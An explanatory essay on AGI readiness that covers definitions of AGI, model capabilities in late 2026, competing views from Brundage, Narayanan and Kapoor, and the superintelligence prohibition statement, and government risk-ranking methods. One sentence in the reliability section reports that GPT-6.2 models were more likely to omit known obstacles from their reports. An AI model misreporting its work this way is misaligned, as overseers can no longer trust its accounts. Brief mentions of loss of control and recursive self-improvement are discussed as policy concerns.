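# AGI readiness: what it would take for the world to be prepared for transformative AI

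## What AGI and transformative AI mean, and where AI stands

AGI readiness is the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, such as programming, accounting, legal analysis and scientific research. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, have said they intend to build it, according to *AGI*, an undated briefing from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

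Much of the preparation falls to those companies, which have to make their systems safe and protect them from theft. Governments have to write rules and be able to act in an emergency. Hospitals, banks and schools have to cope with AI that is already in use, and workers have to cope with changes in demand for their labour. Some questions would remain even if every system did exactly what its users asked, such as who holds power over AI and whether AI systems have moral standing. How urgent all this is depends on what AGI means and how close existing systems come to it, and people who work on AI disagree about both.

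### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud gave an early definition of AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Later writers have defined AGI by the breadth of a system's thinking, the work it can do, or its effect on the economy.

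In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI by cognitive ability, as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They adapt psychological tests designed for people and sort them into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, each worth 10 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and it makes the total hard to interpret, because a system that could never retain anything new could still score 90. The score also leaves out professional know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

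OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that this leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make "most". Language models drafted most of the study's text, and the researchers checked and revised it. METR's briefing sets a stricter bar, requiring a system that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last for months.

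Some definitions are based on a system's economic effects rather than its capabilities. METR lists two: $100 billion in profits, which the press has reported as a test that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on, and growth in world output of 10 per cent a year, a figure from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Anyone can check such numbers, but they depend on the market as well as on what the system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or build a fully general system and earn nothing from it because it kept the system to itself.

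Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy defined the term in 2016, also using the agricultural revolution as a comparison. Forecasters have since proposed numerical thresholds, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Transformative AI could exist without AGI, since many specialised systems might together transform society even if none is general. An AGI might also change very little if its developer never released it.

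### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters add to the confusion because they predict dates for different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. The first is capability, when some system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products and workplaces adopt the capability. The third is social change, when the effects become measurable in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

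AGI could exist for years before it changes society, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. Suppose that in 2030 a company's internal model passes every test of expert work that its staff can devise. The company holds the model back for two years while lawyers and regulators examine it. Banks and hospitals then spend a decade rebuilding their systems and retraining their staff, and by 2045 the change shows up in employment statistics.

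Long gaps have some historical precedent. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. But software spreads faster than electrical wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable systems might speed up their own deployment, so past gaps are a weak guide.

At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, there is already a gap between the AI that exists and the AI that has been deployed. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data in 2026 and saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

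Definitions explain only some of the disagreement. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues reason that full automation requires deployment as well as capability, but warn that wording alone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Even people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

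### AI systems in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models date from November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, taking the lead from Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects.

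Besides answering questions, models of this kind browse the web, write and run code, and operate a computer through many steps towards a goal. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that on OpenAI's test of everyday errands, such as shopping and meal planning, the company's December 2025 model scored 49.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 80 per cent. All of these scores come from OpenAI itself, so they are weaker evidence than independent results would be.

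METR, an outside evaluator, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-4 could complete tasks of about 4 minutes, GPT-5 about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, about 12 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The true figure for Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest problems. METR added longer tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On the new scale, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, according to a press account relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

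METR's charts generally show the task length at which a model succeeds 50 or 80 per cent of the time, so a model that "can finish" week-long tasks by this measure may still fail at half of them. The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs, with clear goals and answers that a program can check. An employee often has to work out what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was good.

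The models did badly on work of that looser kind in the November update. METR had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects this weakness with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. Developers can apply it easily to code and mathematics, where software checks the answer, but much less easily to a choice between research directions.

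Reliability is another limit. In Artificial Analysis's test of analysts' work with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It therefore got more than a third of them wrong at least once. The models also do not always report their work accurately. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

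AI performance varies from field to field in ways that are hard to predict. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly at software engineering, a field where AI has otherwise advanced quickly.

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that test results are much of a guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the models handle far shorter tasks in practice than forecast, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. He largely leaves out Anthropic because it has not published data of the same quality.

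### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and that it was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

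Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 graphics processors were coming online next, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. Nvidia sells those processors, so Huang had a financial interest in the claim.

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model explores an unfamiliar environment, infers its rules and plans its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in one set-up and 62.7 per cent in another. The scores differed because the set-ups used different harnesses, the software around a model that supplies it with information and manages its memory. The standard harness lets a model keep notes. The harness behind the higher score also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026) explains.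 Customers always use a model with some harness, so the higher score is meaningful, but the lower one allows a fairer comparison between developers.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, declined to draw Brockman's conclusion from either number. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) reports that the foundation saw significant progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, its reason is that the test consists of closed puzzles and does not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

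Other evaluators reached different conclusions depending on their criteria. The research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools, though its analysts conceded that the learning they observed lasts only for a single session and that the collaboration is still unreliable. The AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient. It listed separately the abilities for which it knew of no comparable tests, so that readers would not mistake a lack of testing for a proven inability. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, uses the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others.

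On 29 September President Trump ordered US federal agencies to use the term "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Under the order, the new term has the same definition that "artificial intelligence" had in federal law, according to Infobae.

Whether Brockman and Huang are right depends on how AGI is defined. If it is defined by cognitive ability, Astra's results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 give their claim some support, although Forrester's remark about single sessions suggests that the memory gap seen in GPT-5 has not closed. If it is defined by economic effect, their claim has no support, because world output is growing far more slowly than 10 per cent a year. If it is defined by economically useful work, the evidence falls short. Current models can do a great deal of well-specified work, but they make errors and have weak judgment, so people still have to choose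 the task and check the result.

### Hazard, vulnerability, risk and safeguard

A model can be dangerous without being AGI. Sarma and colleagues expect that systems may pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion before they meet any of the definitions. OpenAI already rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating that GPT-6 Astra received first. According to a column on Mondaq, the rating means that a model can find unknown flaws and break into well-protected systems unaided.

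When specialists describe such dangers, a hazard is anything that can cause harm, and a vulnerability is a weakness that lets a hazard cause it. Risk is the likelihood of the harm combined with its severity. A safeguard is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe.

A pan of hot oil on a stove is a hazard, and curtains hanging beside it are a vulnerability. The risk combines the chance that the oil sets the house on fire with the damage and injuries that would follow. A lid, a smoke alarm and a fire station are safeguards. The same terms apply to an AI model that can break into computers. That ability is the hazard, and a hospital's outdated software is a vulnerability. The hospital can lower its risk by updating the software, whatever the developer does to the model. The history of fire also suggests that safeguards tend to come late. People have used fire habitually for at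 least 400,000 years, and according to the Mondaq column, almost every protection against it came after a disaster.

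## Competing definitions of readiness

### The AGI Readiness team at OpenAI

The term "AGI readiness" comes from OpenAI, where Miles Brundage led a team of that name until October 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's job as thinking about policies that would help both the company and society prepare for AGI. In his last post there, Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board.

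Brundage announced his departure from OpenAI on 23 October 2024 in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, which defines being ready for AGI as "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". A company could meet only part of this definition, for example by building a well-behaved model but letting thieves copy it. Brundage referred to "increasingly capable" systems because he thinks the term AGI encourages people to see a single threshold rather than many degrees of capability. His team had been working on a scheme of levels to replace the term.

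He wrote that, by his own definition, "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He added that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. This is his account of their views, though he was well placed to know them.

OpenAI broke up the team when Brundage left. The team's economists went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. OpenAI spread the other staff among several teams and gave some projects to a new group called Mission Alignment. Meyer treats this as a further sign that safety was becoming less of a priority at OpenAI, where about half the safety staff had left by that August. Brundage, however, said he left because he found the limits on what he could publish too tight, wanted to be independent of the industry, and had already told the executives and board much of what he thought was missing. The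 staff's work may have continued, but the reorganization separated people who had been studying policy and economics together.

### Ready now and on track

Brundage distinguishes being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. A town with a half-built flood wall is not ready for a flood, but it is on track if the builders will finish before the river next rises. If the rains come early, the town can fall behind even though work on the wall has not slowed. A company can likewise work steadily on its safeguards and still fall behind if its models improve faster than it expected. Being ready now also doesn't guarantee being ready later, since a bank whose defences work against this year's models may have no plan for next year's.

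In Brundage's view, whether companies and governments are on track depends on how safety culture develops inside the companies, how regulation changes their incentives, what AI turns out to be able to do and how hard it is to make safe. A claim to be ready now can be tested, for instance in a drill, but a claim to be on track is a forecast that people can reasonably disagree about for years. Brundage did not give a forecast, but he thought the gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

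Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is more optimistic. In his *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, he asks how prepared people are for catastrophic risks and answers, "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Sayash Kapoor sound less confident in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they call governments' efforts to make society more resilient "underwhelming" and say they do not expect a smooth transition by default.

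### The four blanks in a claim of readiness

Brundage and Narayanan do not necessarily contradict each other, because a claim of readiness is incomplete until the speaker names who is ready, for which model capability, by when, and at what accepted level of risk.

Brundage partly specifies who must be ready by separating OpenAI's readiness to handle powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, which includes regulating OpenAI. A definition of readiness can easily leave out the accepted level of risk, which matters because no organisation can reduce its risk to zero and different organisations will tolerate different amounts. Brundage notes that a company's interests can diverge from society's, and that companies have a reason to cut corners when they cannot check whether their rivals are doing so. A level of risk that is acceptable to a developer may therefore be too high for everyone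 else.

The table below fills in the blanks for three invented organisations on the same day.

| Who | Model capability | By when | Accepted risk | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Public release next month | One harmful answer per 100,000 hostile requests | Ready |
| Finance ministry | Doing most office work more cheaply than staff | The budget three years from now | A 2 per cent shortfall in tax revenue | Not ready, but on track |
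| Hospital | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Tonight | One hour without patient records | Not ready |

The developer has added filters to its model to block dangerous requests. Its testers sent a million hostile requests and got eight harmful answers, so the developer meets its own standard.

The hospital is not ready for the same model capability. The filters protect it only against that one developer's model, and an attacker can use another. Kapoor and Narayanan write that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. They name hospitals, schools and power grids among the systems that are still poorly defended. This hospital needs two days to restore its records from a backup, but it has set itself a limit of one hour.

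The ministry has more time. It depends on income tax, so it will need other revenue if AI takes over much of the country's office work. Brundage mentions taxes on robots and computing power, and a value-added tax on AI. He also asks whether governments should instead adjust their ordinary taxes if returns to capital grow faster than wages. The ministry has not chosen yet. Its economists will report next year and parliament can legislate the year after, which is soon enough unless the automation comes early.

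The hospital would need a separate answer for the AI it uses itself. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the essay behind the slides, explains that the tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is information that comes too late for an early warning.

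### Adoption readiness and readiness for risk

Most national rankings of AI readiness measure adoption readiness, which is the ability of a country or organisation to take up AI and benefit from it. Readiness for risk is the ability to prevent harm from AI, or to withstand it and recover, and a country can have either kind of readiness without the other.

The United States comes close to being an example. *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up to their 2025 essay, puts Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones in model quality. China was much further behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training, which help AI spread through an economy. By those measures the United States had strong adoption readiness. Yet in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had still seen no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection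 for safety researchers, even though people on both sides of the AI debate support all three. Companies fill part of the gap, for instance with OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, but the two researchers consider such efforts insufficient.

Conversely, a small country with slow internet and few AI users would rank low on AI adoption, but if its hospitals keep paper records and its engineers can run the power grid by hand, it might get through a cyberattack that paralysed a richer neighbour.

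Such a country would also miss most of the benefits of AI, and its defenders would have little practice with the tools that attackers use. Narayanan and Kapoor agree on a related point with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) reports that both sides think deploying AI can strengthen a society's defences, because defenders learn how to use it.

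### Components that add up and components that are all necessary

Readiness has many components. Sometimes strength in one makes up for weakness in another, so it makes sense to add their scores. In other cases every component is necessary, and a failure in one leaves the world unprepared even if the others are strong.

Suppose a developer scores five components of its readiness from 0 to 1. It gives itself 0.9 each for testing, monitoring, incident reporting and staff training, and 0 for protection against theft. The average is 0.72, but if all five components are necessary, the developer's overall readiness is its lowest score, 0. The lowest score is the better guide here because a thief could copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer's other measures would not restrain that copy.

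If five necessary components each work 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, all five work together only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). By contrast, two independent barriers that back each other up, each stopping 90 per cent of attacks, together stop 99 per cent. But failures are often not independent, since one flaw in widely used software may open both barriers at once.

Kapoor and Narayanan use this reasoning when they argue that relying on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle. Such a policy has a single point of failure, whereas if defences are spread across society, some can still work when others fail. They reason the opposite way about economic growth, where they expect the weakest sector to limit growth in the long run.

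Most organisations need some components that can substitute for each other and some that can't, and an average score hides that difference. A hospital's generator, for example, can stand in for a failed power line, but neither can replace nurses who know how to work without computers.

### The case against preparing for AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AGI is an event to prepare for. In *AGI is not a milestone* they contrast it with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and its use immediately affected the war. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would have no such clear starting point and no immediate impact, and that businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced it had built AGI. The reaction to OpenAI's "AGI era" announcement in September 2026 supports their claim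 about the lack of a clear starting point, since expert evaluators disagreed about whether the same model was AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades because new capabilities take time to come into widespread use. A study cited in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that their use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

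Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about danger separates capability from power. Capability is how well a system can solve a task, and power is its ability to change the world. A model might be capable of running a power station, but it has no power over one until somebody connects it. People decide what to connect, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no level of capability at which losing control becomes inevitable.

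They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, instead of preparing for AGI. Their example is the response to computer worms, programs that spread across networks by themselves and caused billions of dollars in damage. Software makers patched their products faster, tested them automatically and paid outsiders who reported flaws. The same approach would mean stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which helps against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* clarifies that they do not regard AI's effects as predictable. They prefer resilience because it does not depend on predicting those effects.

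Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of what they call extraordinary interventions. These restrict an activity before anyone has shown harm, place the burden on people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They do not rule these interventions out, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software for fear it would help criminals. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

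*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption. It grants that hospitals were slow to adopt tools like Epic's, which needed committees, contracts and training. But it cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without involving their institutions. The figure shows that a hospital's official procedures can be a poor guide to the AI in use there, though it does not show how much the doctors relied on ChatGPT.

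The adopters who matter most in their scenario are governments, armed forces and AI companies. A company needs nobody's permission to use its own models for research. If those models helped to build better ones in a fast enough loop, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *AGI is not a milestone* that they could be wrong about this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, and they want early warning of it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is relevant evidence, though a doubling is far from the runaway progress in the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change.

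Much of their criticism does not apply to Brundage's definition, which concerns increasingly capable AI and does not depend on AGI arriving at a particular moment. Resilience is a form of preparation, and anyone who claims to have it must still fill in the four blanks. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should restrict AI developers as well as make everyone else more resilient.

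The disagreement is also about timing. In the Asterisk essay, both groups agree that AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within ten years. They define strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people. The three *AI 2027* authors who took part gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build such systems in a laboratory and think it would take long experience in the real world. High test scores cannot settle the matter, because both groups thought AI might master most existing tests by 2027 or 2028.

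### The case for prohibition first

Other critics think preparation should come before the technology. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, released a statement on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

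The signatories fill in three of the four blanks with humanity as a whole, superintelligence, and a high standard of safety, and they leave the date open. Preparation usually has to be finished before a technology arrives, but under their proposal developers would not build superintelligence until people were ready.

They argue that nobody yet knows how to control a system that outperforms people at most tasks, and that a mistake could be irreversible. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Bengio, who wants scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, whether on their own or through misuse. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, says developers must not release such a technology until they know it cannot escape human control.

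Signatories differ on whether to call the proposal a ban. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told the institute that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that the institute sought in 2023. Both descriptions fit, because the prohibition has conditions for ending but no end date. It works as a safety requirement if researchers can solve the problem of control, and as a permanent ban if they cannot.

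The statement would require public agreement as well as proof of control. This condition reflects a wider worry that even controllable systems could leave people without work or political influence. In a US poll the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 5 per cent figure does not establish this, because someone can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

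People would also need to agree on a definition of superintelligence before anyone could enforce a ban. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The text accompanying the statement, reproduced in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A model that is superhuman at mathematics but has a poor memory might meet Hardin's definition but not the stricter one.

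Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to controlling the spread of AI also apply to a prohibition. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, yet limiting their spread still took decades of diplomacy and inspections. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are public and rival states can catch up within months. They therefore expect governments to need ever stricter controls, such as licences for new models and limits on open-weight ones. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls could fail in a society that had prepared no other defence.

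Computer chips may be the bottleneck they say is missing. A year before the statement, Brundage noted that computing hardware is detectable and quantifiable and comes from a very concentrated supply chain. Governments could in principle monitor who has enough of it to train the largest models. He also warned that the US office overseeing chip exports was badly short of staff and money. How well a prohibition could work therefore depends partly on how much computing power superintelligence would need and how quickly that amount falls.

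It is also unclear what evidence would satisfy the scientific condition. Researchers can test methods of control on weaker systems, but those methods may stop working on a system that is smarter than its testers. Supporters of the prohibition can answer that this is why no one should build such a system yet. But waiting would not protect the hospital in the table, because the models that threaten it already exist.

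LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that governments should keep their options open. It assumes that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that its capabilities and risks are deeply uncertain, and that governments will have to oversee it in some form. It concludes that governments should now build the capacity to act, even though they don't yet know which measures they will need. Ministers could do this without deciding whether Narayanan and Kapoor or the signatories are right, though they would still have to choose which capacities to fund first.

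## Deciding what to prepare for when forecasts disagree

Governments usually decide which protections to fund by estimating how likely each event is and how much harm it would do, then preparing first for the events that score highest on both. In the simplest version, planners multiply the two numbers. A flood with a 10 per cent chance of killing 100 people has an expected toll of 10 deaths. An explosion with a 1 per cent chance of killing 500 has an expected toll of 5, so planners would prepare for the flood first.

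This works for hazards with a long record, because planners can count how often they have happened. Nobody has such a record for AGI.

### How the UK ranks its risks

According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials place each risk on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The lowest likelihood level is below 0.2 per cent, and the highest is above 25 per cent. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic and covers human welfare, essential services, the economy and four other kinds of harm. They rate the impact of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25 per cent. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

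Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious events, such as cyberattacks, over the next two years and of all other events over the next five. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-year limit for emerging risks in general, which is stricter than the government's current guide. It also reports a minimum likelihood of once in 100,000 years. A five-year limit includes a dangerous system that forecasters expect in 2030 but excludes one they expect in 2035.

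Until 2019, the UK had a separate national security assessment that looked 20 years ahead. In a 2023 debate, the astronomer Lord Rees called for a return to a 20-year view because threats such as engineered pandemics may grow every year (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). Hilton told Parliament in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, based on twelve interviews with civil servants, that officials did too little to explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

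AI is not on the grid because officials class it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. They assess chronic risks by a different method, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) added that the science ministry keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The government has therefore considered the danger, but the register that emergency planners use treats AI as something that worsens other emergencies, such as cyberattacks, and not as an emergency in its own right.

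### The spread of AGI forecasts

Even with a longer horizon, officials would not know where on the grid to put AGI, because forecasts of its arrival differ so widely. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of frontier developers expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing power, centre on the 2030s. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave later dates, 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation. But the equivalent survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164.

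Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so planners can't simply pick the best forecaster. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. People who forecast well over a few months may do badly over decades. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, while the best forecasters often lack technical knowledge. No evidence shows how much weight each group deserves. Sarma and colleagues consider growth in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier predicted dates, to be fairly robust signals, but they give little weight to any particular date.

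Suppose one adviser puts the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 0.1 per cent, and another puts it at 10 per cent. Both expect the impact to be catastrophic. On the UK's risk grid, the first estimate falls in the lowest likelihood band and the second in the second-highest. The expected harm differs by a factor of 100, so the risk's ranking depends mostly on which adviser officials believe.

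### Influenza planning before COVID-19

Even a sound ranking can lead to poor preparation. The UK rated pandemic influenza its most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before COVID-19. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, when Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Their reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives an expected 22,500 deaths a year, far more than most other risks could produce.

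The 2014 and 2019 assessments assumed that an outbreak of a new infectious disease other than influenza would cause 200 deaths. Officials based this scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which never became a pandemic. They had no scenario for a pandemic of a disease other than influenza.

This gap affected what officials prepared. In the influenza scenario, they assumed mass illness was inevitable, so they planned to cope with the sick and the dead. In the smaller scenario, they assumed basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak. They did not consider a new disease that would require contact tracing across a whole country. Mengesha and colleagues add that officials failed to anticipate spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19.

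The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepts that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, but criticises officials for relying too heavily on a single scenario and its likelihood. It rejects the excuse that COVID-19 was unforeseeable, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. It recommends assessing a wider range of scenarios. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* reports Roger Hargreaves, director of the UK's emergency planning secretariat, as saying that the British approach was seen around the world as a model before COVID-19.

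Katharine Hammond, who ran the same secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had. She thought it better to build good general capabilities and adapt them quickly. Any proposal to plan for many AI scenarios needs to address both points.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for choosing without an agreed forecast. Planners describe many plausible futures and look for actions that do reasonably well in most of them, instead of choosing the best action for the most likely future.

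Suppose a health ministry can afford one of two projects. A detector for one particular virus would save 1,000 lives if that virus caused the next outbreak and none otherwise. A team of contact tracers would save 500 lives whichever virus caused it. If the chance of that virus is 60 per cent, the detector would save 600 lives on average, more than the tracers. If the chance is 40 per cent, it would save only 400 on average, and the tracers are better. A ministry that doesn't trust either estimate has good reason to choose the tracers, because they would save 500 lives whatever the chance is.

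Mengesha and colleagues note that American defence planners, financial supervisors and Dutch flood planners already use methods of this kind. Their contribution is to apply them to AI emergencies. They collect scenarios, list the actions a government might need to take, rate each action in each scenario, and use a rule to decide what to build first.

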